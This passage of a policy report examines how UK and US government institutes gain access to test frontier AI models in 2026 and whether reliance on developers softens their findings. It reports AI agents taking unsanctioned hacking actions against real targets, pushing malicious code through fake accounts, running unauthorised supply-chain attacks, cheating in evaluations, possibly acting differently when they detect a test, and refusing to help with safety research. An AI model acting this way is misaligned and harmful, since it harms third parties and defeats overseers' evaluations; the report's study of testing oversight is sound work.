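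A British law could change the institute's relationship with developers more easily than its relationship with the US government. Parliament can require a company that does business in Britain to submit a model for testing. If the US government forbade the same company to share that model with foreigners, the company would have to break one country's law. In June, Anthropic decided how to respond to an American order in less than a day. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American parent, and the reported request did not mention it.

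### The position in December 2026

The government responded to the autumn's events mainly with money and diplomacy. The Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to 10 Downing Street. AISI's £120 million is part of this. The money will pay for more staff and computing power, making the institute more useful to developers. That gives them more reason to cooperate but does not oblige them to.

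At the end of November Burnham told the Commons Liaison Committee that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", at which systems could improve themselves without human direction. AISI's two directors had briefed him on the growing risks in a letter, which the institute published at his request as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham had also questioned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about their research. He called for an international agreement on four guardrails, including that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and he wants the members to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these guardrails.

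The guardrail on independent checks would go some way towards a right of access if governments made it law, but for now Burnham is only asking for cooperation. Smith reported in October that ministers were seeking a power to inspect AI companies, but Downing Street's summary of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill does not mention one. The only amendment Downing Street announced would commit the government to review whether the new rules should cover government services. British law still does not require developers to show AISI their next models.

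## The US institute's access, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company are all American, so CAISI, unlike AISI, does not have to worry that a foreign government will tell these companies to delay its access. It has had more trouble from its own government. During 2026 the White House forced out one director, stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments and had its officials report to presidential advisers. Developers still seem to have kept supplying it with models.

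### From the 2023 pledges to a new mission

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, promised the Biden administration that they would test their models before release, with some help from independent experts. No government testing institute existed yet. On 30 October Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report some of their own test results but gave no agency the right to test models itself. Within days the Commerce Department announced the institute that became CAISI.

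The US institute's first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, covered "major new models" before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Unless the unpublished text defined "major", a company could withhold an upgrade by arguing that it was too small to count. The agreements also did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

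Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The compulsory reporting duty ended with it, but the voluntary agreements survived because the companies had made them directly with NIST. The duty was easier to undo than a statute would have been, because it rested on an executive order that the next president could cancel on his own.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed the institute CAISI and made it what NIST later called "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and research on commercial AI. This role could strengthen CAISI's independence as a tester, because a company that wants to deal with Washington has to deal with CAISI and would find it awkward to refuse the institute a model. But the role could also compromise that independence, since an office responsible for relations with an industry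 has a reason not to upset it, even if nobody threatens the office's access.

### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Evaluators from other agencies would give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, said the agreements would help "scale our work in the public interest".

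The announcement's figure of more than 40 completed evaluations is not limited to unreleased models, and NIST did not say how many of those it included. The figure followed a sentence that covered tests before release, tests after release and "other research". CAISI also tests foreign models, and it needs nobody's permission to test open-weight ones, so the total does not show how often developers gave it access before release.

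None of this access had a basis in statute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 analysis, notes that the law does not set out CAISI's responsibilities and that neither developers nor other officials have to listen to it. One bill in Congress would change that. In the meantime, the secretary who set CAISI's mission could revoke it.

CAISI had about $15 million to spend in 2026, by Transformer's count. That is the usual figure of $10 million plus half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Three more developers therefore meant considerably more work for a small office, though it had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington.

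Within weeks the announcement disappeared from the department's website. White House officials told CAISI to take it down while they finished an executive order on AI, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times. There is no sign that the agreements themselves lapsed.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

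The White House had planned to sign a very similar order in late May and had invited AI executives to the Oval Office to watch. According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, it cancelled the signing after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" on America's lead over China.

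Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It allowed the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in the May draft. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that an earlier draft would have made the review compulsory.

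Two of the three men who lobbied the president against the May draft run companies that build frontier models. This is one of the clearest recorded cases of developers influencing how the US government tests AI. But it was ordinary lobbying and did not involve a tester who feared losing access. CAISI would have been just as exposed to it with a legal right to test.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), applies to any "covered frontier model", meaning a model whose advanced cyber capabilities reach a threshold set through a classified benchmarking process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials. The order would not cover a model that was very good at helping novices make pathogens but mediocre at hacking.

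A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model it is developing meets the threshold. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners.

Under the second step, if a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March and to the public on 1 June, the government's 30 days would end on 1 March, three months before the public launch. News reports often shortened this step to 30 days before release, which doesn't distinguish between the two dates. If the developer launched straight to the public, it is unclear when the 30 days would fall. The order also sets a maximum but no minimum, so two days of access would comply.

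The order created a second route to unreleased models alongside CAISI's agreements, and the two differ in several ways:

| | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA; Commerce and NIST are consulted |
| Which models | "Major new models", in the 2024 agreements | Models above a classified cyber threshold |
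| Which risks | National security risks in general | Hacking |
| When | Before and after public release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| May a developer refuse? | Yes | Yes |

The order forbids using this process to create a licence or any other compulsory approval for new models. It also provides for "nondisclosure requirements" to protect what developers hand over. These are reasonable for trade secrets, but a developer could cite them to oppose publishing an embarrassing result, and the public does not know how officials worded them.

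Lawyers and analysts doubted that taking part would feel voluntary. The administration appeared to want much the same result as compulsory approval without imposing it, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that a government role in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. It had sued to overturn its designation as a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology.

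The Congressional Research Service worried that the review would miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the classified threshold was too narrow, or 30 days was too short. It also noted that the order provided no new funding.

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The NSA is therefore likely to use the models it assesses. Like AISI, such an agency wants developers to keep supplying it, but it can offer them contracts and classified intelligence in return.

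### The export order against Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models, Commerce Secretary Lutnick barred foreign citizens from access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. His order led Anthropic to cut off every customer, including US citizens. It also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, which would be explained by US export law, since that law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

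The two orders do not conflict legally, because Executive Order 14409 left every department's existing powers intact, including the power to control exports. But a developer had good reason that month to wonder what would happen if it refused a request described as voluntary.

CAISI belongs to the department that issued the export order, but it was only peripherally involved, according to Transformer. Fall's office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and he reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. Those tests had little apparent effect on the decision. Transformer describes a struggle for influence among Sacks, the Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Fall was not among the seven officials Politico named as taking part in the early discussions. He held technical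 meetings with Anthropic and the administration the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles then pressed Commerce to help Anthropic reopen access.

The government had test results, but no rule linked them to its action. The classified threshold was not due until 1 August, and Lutnick did not have to show that Fable 5 exceeded a set level of danger or explain what Anthropic would have to fix. Officials may have had intelligence that justified acting immediately. If so, outsiders cannot check it, and other developers could not learn from the case how to avoid the same treatment.

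The episode also shows that Commerce could, within hours, stop a company from distributing a model, but CAISI could not make the same company hand one over for testing. The government therefore depends on developers for the evidence it needs to decide well whether to block a model. Developers might cooperate more to avoid a surprise, or they might show the government less because a frank disclosure could give it grounds for a ban. The record is still too short to tell which effect is larger.

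A developer that fears an export order is less likely to punish CAISI for a harsh report. In the model of softening set out earlier, this lowers *q*, the chance of losing access after a candid report. But a tester who has watched officials shut down a product within hours may still hedge a finding because of what the White House might do with it.

### The unpublished testing framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they finished by the 1 August deadline. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the framework covered only cyberattacks and that the government was inviting developers to take part but not requiring them to.

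On 4 August the White House briefed companies on its AI framework. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that day, and the framework was likely to resemble the tests already under way. Companies that missed the briefing would have to decide whether to join a scheme they had not read. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the briefing had largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the text published. By early September federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over the framework, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026).

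On 10 September the framework's text was still secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither the government nor the companies had to release results or even disclose that a review had taken place. The public knew that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Axios. He called the process "productive". AISI tested the same model and published some of its findings before the end of the month.

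There is a case for the secrecy. In Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, the columnist Reed argues that the science of testing is too young for there to be much to hide. He thinks the framework mainly gives the government early knowledge of what is coming, including offensive cyber capabilities that it would want to keep private anyway. Secrecy also helps because a developer that knew the cyber threshold could aim just below it, much as Gujarat's pollution auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit.

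The order weakens this second argument by letting officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The companies may learn roughly where the threshold lies while the public does not. Critics also accept that some details should stay classified. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* proposes withholding only what would help an attacker and publishing the rest, such as the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one. Without these, it argues, people can suspect cronyism whenever a model passes and political revenge whenever one fails.

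The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to concentrating authority in the NSA, whose director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. It recommends bringing in research centres that already work for the Pentagon, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. They could catch the NSA's mistakes, but only on models that developers agree to submit.

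### Two directors gone and no reports

In April 2026 CAISI appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its director, but the White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, and the Wall Street Journal found officials who thought the same. Both accounts of the motive are second-hand, but the outlets reported them separately.

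Burns had a potential conflict of interest because he had recently worked for one developer and would have been judging its models and those of its rivals. The usual remedy is to keep such a person out of decisions about the former employer, and whoever appointed him must have known where he had worked. If the White House did remove him because it was feuding with Anthropic, his successors had reason to keep their distance from a company that the president's staff disliked. That pressure would make a tester harsher on Anthropic, or at least slower to defend it, and so would counteract any leniency that came from depending on the company for access.

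Fall took over and resigned after a few months. The Associated Press reported in November that the head of NIST has also been acting director since then. An acting director who also runs NIST is poorly placed to insist on publishing something that a developer or the White House would rather not make public.

By then CAISI had not published a model assessment for months. In June the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told it to stop publishing while they implemented the executive order, though it continued testing for the government's own use. Cairncross's office later asked two developers to withhold new models from AISI. A White House spokeswoman said Cairncross was protecting the public while promoting innovation, but some officials resented his growing influence and thought the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

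The stated reason for the halt does not explain well why it lasted so long. The framework was complete by 1 August, and that month members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The reports had still not resumed in November. Officials may have decided that findings about hacking were too sensitive to publish. That would be defensible for some of the findings, but it would not explain why all the reports stopped.

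Some joint work still came out through a partner. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with CAISI. Scale ran it on about 30 models and found that they usually answered questions they had identified as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. This research is useful, but the public can't learn from it what CAISI found when it tested a particular developer's unreleased model.

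The halt makes it harder to judge whether CAISI softens its findings for developers, because there is little published material from the second half of 2026. System cards do not fill the gap. Transformer points out that those for GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found none, told the developers privately, or been unable to let them mention its findings.

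In June, OpenAI defended CAISI and called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. This support does not necessarily mean that OpenAI considered CAISI a lenient tester, because the alternative was a classified review by security agencies that might slow down the company's launches. CAISI also had expertise and existing relationships with the leading companies, as OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters.

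### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage CAISI. That would have been around April, when the White House removed Burns. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made.

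The Associated Press gave a slightly different account on 8 November. Two former officials told the AP that the administration had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. CAISI officially remained part of Commerce. With a formal transfer, Congress would at least have known whom to question about a withheld report.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise decisions on matters from cybersecurity to bioweapons. They also said it might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry, though none pointed to a finding that had been changed. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, said officials were treating model safety as a national security matter that required secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He wanted them to explain their decisions publicly.

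Others thought that working closely with the president's staff could bring CAISI prominence and perhaps money. The events of June give this view some support. CAISI had tested Anthropic's model but had almost no say in what happened to it, while people with direct access to the president debated the decision. If CAISI's staff had taken part in those discussions, their evidence might have had more influence.

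Britain's experience suggests that a testing institute can be close to political leaders and still publish critical findings. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. After the move, AISI published unflattering findings about GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5. CAISI's more serious problem is that one of the officials it now reports to told it to stop publishing. If a rule protected publication, CAISI could gain influence from working with the White House and still keep the public informed.

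### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced another body on 4 October, the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He is a former Wall Street lawyer and Securities and Exchange Commission chair with no background in the technology industry, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The other leaders Trump named come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. None of them is from Commerce. The force answers to the president and Wiles, and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and what the government should do, which gives it until about the start of February 2027.

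Clayton has called the task force a "cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). He says his priority is how companies report incidents, and he is considering making those reports compulsory. He has not given the force a role in testing models before release. Its report could recommend such a role, or new duties for CAISI, but the force is chartered to propose ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities, which have never given CAISI a right to test a model.

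The administration has also encouraged companies to arrange their own checks. Companies that signed the White House Accord, a voluntary pact from September, agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of December, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. In comments to the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role government testing plays if the largest companies are hiring their own evaluators.

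After the meeting that set the auditing deadline, officials and company representatives jointly reaffirmed a US government assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography posed no immediate, widespread threat to security. The assessment may well be right, but companies that had made some of the discoveries helped announce it, and CAISI, the civilian body best placed to explain the evidence to the public, had stopped publishing its own assessments in June.

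## Whether published findings show signs of deference

A tester that wanted to protect its access would probably publish few severe findings about developers whose consent it needs, and be harsher on open-weight models, which it can test without asking. It might also omit the names of models or delay a report until after the launch. If a developer cut off access after a critical report, the tester would have a reason to soften its next one, though the cutoff would not prove that it had already softened anything.

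Each of these signs could have another cause:

| Sign | What else could produce it |
|---|---|
| Few severe findings about consenting developers | The models did well, or the developer fixed the flaws before release |
| Harsher reports on open-weight models | These models have weaker safeguards, or a government wants to show that foreign models are inferior |
| Missing names | The report is about a trend, or naming the weakest model would point attackers to it |
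| Reports that appear after release | The model arrived late, or the testers needed time to check their results |
| Loss of access after criticism | Coincidence, or a decision by the developer's home government |

### Severe findings about developers that could say no

AISI published a damaging finding on 4 August 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes the July cyber test, which AISI ran 122 times in total with seven models, with the cyber filters off and internet access on. In 10 of those runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. AISI found no resulting harm.

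The institute called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new", but noted that it had seen few events, under very specific conditions, and that its own choices had partly enabled them. These caveats embarrassed AISI at least as much as they may have helped Anthropic. AISI admitted that some of its instructions had wrongly made the task look impossible by permitted means, and that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It also ruled out the excuse that would have helped Anthropic most, by reporting that agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

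However, AISI could hardly have kept this incident secret. A member of the public had already caught the malicious code, and AISI had to warn GitHub, which hosted it, and other affected parties. The report is good evidence that AISI did not soften a finding that outsiders could partly check, but weaker evidence about findings that only AISI and the developer know of.

The September finding on GPT-6 Astra is a better test, because AISI obtained it in a simulation that touched no live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of its runs Astra carried out a supply-chain attack that nobody had authorised. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had again switched off the cyber filters. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions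 to say that only certain local systems were in scope. AISI's main reservation was that the model might have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

This result was awkward for OpenAI, which was promoting Astra as "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries" than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra attracted roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. According to the launch announcement, as quoted by Socket, Sol had gone beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. In AISI's test, Astra did worse than Sol. The tests differed, so both sets of results may be correct, but a tester anxious to please OpenAI could have reported Astra's score without comparing it to Sol's.

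Some alarming findings can be welcome to a developer. In December AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, in all 12 attempts. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. This alarming result also advertises how capable the model is. Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators wondered whether the incidents disclosed in August were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools.

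AISI's caveats about Zero Energy are therefore harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many of them. No human defenders were watching the network, one of Windows' security features was off, and a configuration error had given the models a better starting position than AISI intended. These caveats make the models look less dangerous, which could suit a developer worried about regulation but not one that wants to impress buyers. AISI also warned that the models could probably do more than it had shown. Because some caveats make the models look less capable and others make them look more capable, they do not suggest that AISI was trying to help OpenAI.

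Findings about a model's conduct or safeguards are a better measure of candour, because companies don't advertise that their products ignore instructions. Between July and October 2026, AISI published four unwelcome reports of this kind, all about models from developers whose consent it needed. The first, on 21 July, said that every model AISI had tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations by taking actions that were out of scope or forbidden. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The others were the August and September reports and the October analysis of Mythos 5.

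UK AISI has also published milder results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when used as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two of Anthropic's models often refused to help with the research. Nothing in the report suggests that the institute was lenient, and reporting only serious problems would not make it more trustworthy.

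Much less has been published on biological and chemical weapons. In UK AISI's list of posts from January to late October 2026, the titles and summaries that name a closed model concern hacking or the model's behaviour. The two posts labelled "Chem-Bio" are about open-weight protein models and whether coding agents can rebuild published biological tools. If AISI softens its findings by not publishing them, biology is a likely area for this. But governments also have their strongest reasons for secrecy in biology, and AISI withheld its biology results on both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. A secrecy rule would apply to every developer's results, good or bad, while deference would mainly hide bad ones. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right while AISI publishes neither good nor bad biology results.

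### Models that testers can get without asking

Open-weight models should provide a useful comparison, because their developers cannot punish a tester by withholding them. If relying on developers for access leads an institute to soften its reports, those reports should be blunter about open-weight models than about closed models with similar faults.

In July 2026 AISI compared the hacking abilities of leading open-weight and closed models. It found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The finding was unwelcome to the American companies whose business depends on staying ahead, so AISI's decision to publish it is mild evidence against deference.

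AISI and CAISI also published a joint preliminary assessment that month of Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model. They found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber capability. This result makes the American developers look better commercially, but it is not a harsh finding about Kimi K3's safety, since a model that is worse at hacking is also less dangerous.

CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, appeared on AISI's site after the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing, but the public saw no CAISI assessment of an American developer's unreleased model during the halt. CAISI needs consent to test American models before release but not to test Kimi K3, so one would expect this pattern from a tester protecting its access.

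American national policy would also be expected to produce this pattern. The instruction to stop publishing came from the White House, which has its own reasons to publicise an American lead and to keep quiet about weaknesses in American models. Private repairs would have a similar effect, since a developer can fix a closed model before launch but cannot recall an open-weight one. A tester with no fear of losing access could therefore still publish harsher reports on open-weight models.

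Separating these explanations would require tests of American models that CAISI can evaluate without the developer's permission, such as open-weight ones, or of Chinese models that need permission, such as unreleased ones. If CAISI criticised open-weight models from both countries and was gentle only with closed American ones, access dependence would be a good explanation. If it was gentle with every American model, including those it could download, national policy would be more likely. The assessment of Kimi K3 cannot settle this, because the model is both Chinese and open-weight.

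AISI's reports help a little in telling deference apart from national loyalty, because Britain has less reason than the United States to promote American models. AISI's most damaging findings of 2026 were about closed American models, the opposite of what we would expect if dependence on access made it deferential. The comparison with Chinese models is still rough, because AISI measured how well those models could hack, but measured whether the American models Mythos 5 and Astra stayed within their instructions. A fair comparison would require running the same tests of conduct and safeguards on both groups, then checking whether AISI described equal scores in equally strong words.

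### Names and publication dates

AISI does not always say which model performed badly. In December 2025 it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said that protection "still varies across companies", but its headline findings did not identify the companies or the models. Someone choosing between two AI suppliers could not tell from those findings which one might be easier to abuse.

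There is a reasonable case for leaving names out of a report of this kind. It combined results from many models to show how fast AI was improving, and several of the models would have been obsolete by the time it was published. A ranking by weakness could also help attackers choose a target. Deference might have played a part as well, but AISI attached names to equally unwelcome results the following summer. In August it named Anthropic in its account of the incident, while OpenAI, one of the companies involved, referred to Anthropic only as "another lab".

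The announcement's emphasis is easier to criticise. It began by saying that safeguards were improving and only then mentioned that AISI had found a way round those of every system it tested. The time needed to break a model's safeguards had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold improvement. Computer Weekly ran the story under the headline *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. But the department published both findings together, so it softened the results only mildly, at most. The emphasis was also the choice of the department, which had signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that year, and not necessarily of the testers.

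Timing provides another check. In each of these four cases AISI tested a version of the model before release, and its own report came out afterwards:

| Model | Release | AISI's report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 28 days |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 25 days |
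| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | About 14 days |

An institute can hardly publish before a model's launch without revealing an unreleased product, so the relevant delay is the time between launch and publication. If AISI used delay to protect developers, the findings most embarrassing to them should have taken longest. The report on Astra's misconduct took 25 days, but the one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet took slightly longer, and AISI published on Mythos Preview within days of its announcement. These cases are too few to rule out a tendency to delay.

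The public also had to wait less than 25 days for the bad news about Astra, because OpenAI's system card described the simulated attacks at launch, according to Socket. The launch announcement left them out, so a customer who read only the announcement would have had to wait for AISI. Since OpenAI put the attacks in the system card, it must have accepted that the substance would become public, but it is not known whether it could have stopped AISI from publishing its own version.

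The August report appeared several weeks after Mythos 5 launched, so AISI was not holding it back for a release. OpenAI says the institute told it about the incident on 3 August, a day before publication. A company can object to a report in one day but would struggle to negotiate its wording. AISI's post does not mention developer approval, and both companies responded politely that day. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic as looking "forward to partnering with the UK AISI" to learn more. The companies might have responded this way because they had consented beforehand, but it is equally plausible that they had no say.

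### Did the August report lose AISI its access to Mythos 5.1?

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 four weeks after AISI had blamed one of the company's models for 17 of 19 actions. The timing could suggest a reprisal but does not establish one. If it were a reprisal, AISI and every other tester would have learned that criticism can end access.

The reporting does not support the idea that the exclusion was a reprisal for the August findings. ITPro mentioned the findings towards the end of its story on the exclusion but did not present them as the cause. The only evidence for a reprisal is that the exclusion came after the findings, and the American restrictions on foreign access explain more of what happened.

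That order would be stronger evidence if AISI rarely criticised anyone. Between late July and late October, AISI published unwelcome reports no more than eight weeks apart, so a developer that withheld a model on almost any date in that period, for any reason, would have seemed to be responding to a report.

Anthropic's later behaviour doesn't fit a reprisal well either. On 9 September, eight days after the release, Anthropic said it planned to do its own assessment of Mythos 5's conduct in AISI's tests, and it published the results alongside AISI's analysis in October. This is only modest evidence against a reprisal, because a company can cooperate in public while punishing a tester in private.

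OpenAI's treatment of AISI after the September report is more informative. AISI had contradicted a central claim about OpenAI's new flagship model, but OpenAI still let it test the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports the company's statement that AISI had examined a version of that model before its release in November. This shows that AISI can publish a severe report without losing access, though it doesn't prove that other developers would be as tolerant.

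A document or witness connecting Anthropic's decision with the August report would change this assessment. So would evidence that Anthropic had given Mythos 5.1 to other foreign testers, contrary to what AISI's director wrote.

A milder reprisal is still possible. On the day of the August report, OpenAI said it would review how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards in outside tests. The review was a sensible response to the incident and doesn't suggest a grudge, but a resentful company could use one to refuse AISI the reduced-safeguard models it needs for its most revealing tests. OpenAI had not done so by December, since AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off.

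AISI's staff might have feared a reprisal even if Anthropic never intended one. If so, their next report on an Anthropic model should have been gentler, but it was not. On 23 October, AISI (2026) published its analysis of why Mythos 5 had attacked a real target. The model showed "motivated reasoning" more often than less capable Anthropic models, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). This means its reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it carry on. It would agree that attacking the target was harmful and then attack anyway.

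Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5, but they disagreed publicly about why. Anthropic suggested that improved training may have helped, while AISI said the newer models might simply have recognised that they were in a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI could have accepted Anthropic's more flattering explanation without changing its results. It disagreed even though it had missed out on Mythos 5.1 seven weeks earlier, which suggests that it had not learned to withhold criticism.

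### What could settle the matter

AISI has published severe reports, so it does not always soften its findings. These reports can't show whether it sometimes does, because the public sees only the tests that AISI chose to write about. If it ran 30 tests in a year and published 12, most of the evidence about deference would be in the 18 unpublished tests.

A public register of tests would make those 18 visible. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for much the same purpose. An institute would add an entry when it began a test, listing the developer, the model version, the risks it planned to examine and whether the safeguards were on. The institute would later record whether it had published the results and, if not, the general reason. Entries could stay sealed until the model's release, or for a fixed period if the developer never released it. Outsiders could then see whether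 an institute was more likely to abandon tests of certain developers' models or withhold the results.

Rules set in advance would make unusual decisions easier to spot. An institute could state how soon after release it will publish, when it will name a model, and what score it will treat as a serious finding. All four reports in the table above would have met a 30-day deadline. An institute with that deadline would have to explain why it took 90 days to publish an embarrassing report. The rules would need an exception for details that could help attackers, and the institute should disclose each time it uses it.

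Neither measure shows what an institute left out of a report it published. To find out, a reviewer with security clearance would have to compare the private and public versions. The reviewer would list the findings missing from the public version, ask why each was omitted, and check whether the omissions favoured developers whose consent the institute needed. This comparison would not catch staff who had already softened the private version, so the reviewer should also see the test plans and some of the original transcripts.

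METR's investigation of Anthropic's own testing incidents shows that a company can open its records to an outsider. Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and either side can refuse to extend it. AISI also said in August that it intended to have METR review its July incident. But METR also relies on developers for access, so it may not be the right organisation to judge whether such reliance makes testers lenient. A reviewer who will never need a model from any of these companies would be better.

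Such a review would reveal the most at CAISI, which kept testing for the government's own use after it stopped publishing. If its unpublished assessments of American models were as blunt as AISI's reports, the public would lack information about those models because of government secrecy, not because the testers were timid.

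## A legal right to test models

In the model of softening set out earlier, a tester has no reason to understate a finding if the developer cannot withdraw access. A law that lets a government test a model whether or not its developer agrees would be the most direct way to secure that access. The European Commission has had such a right since August 2026, and politicians in Britain and the United States have proposed others. These schemes could all be called "mandatory testing", but some would have officials examine a model before launch and others only after something has gone wrong.

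### What such a law has to settle

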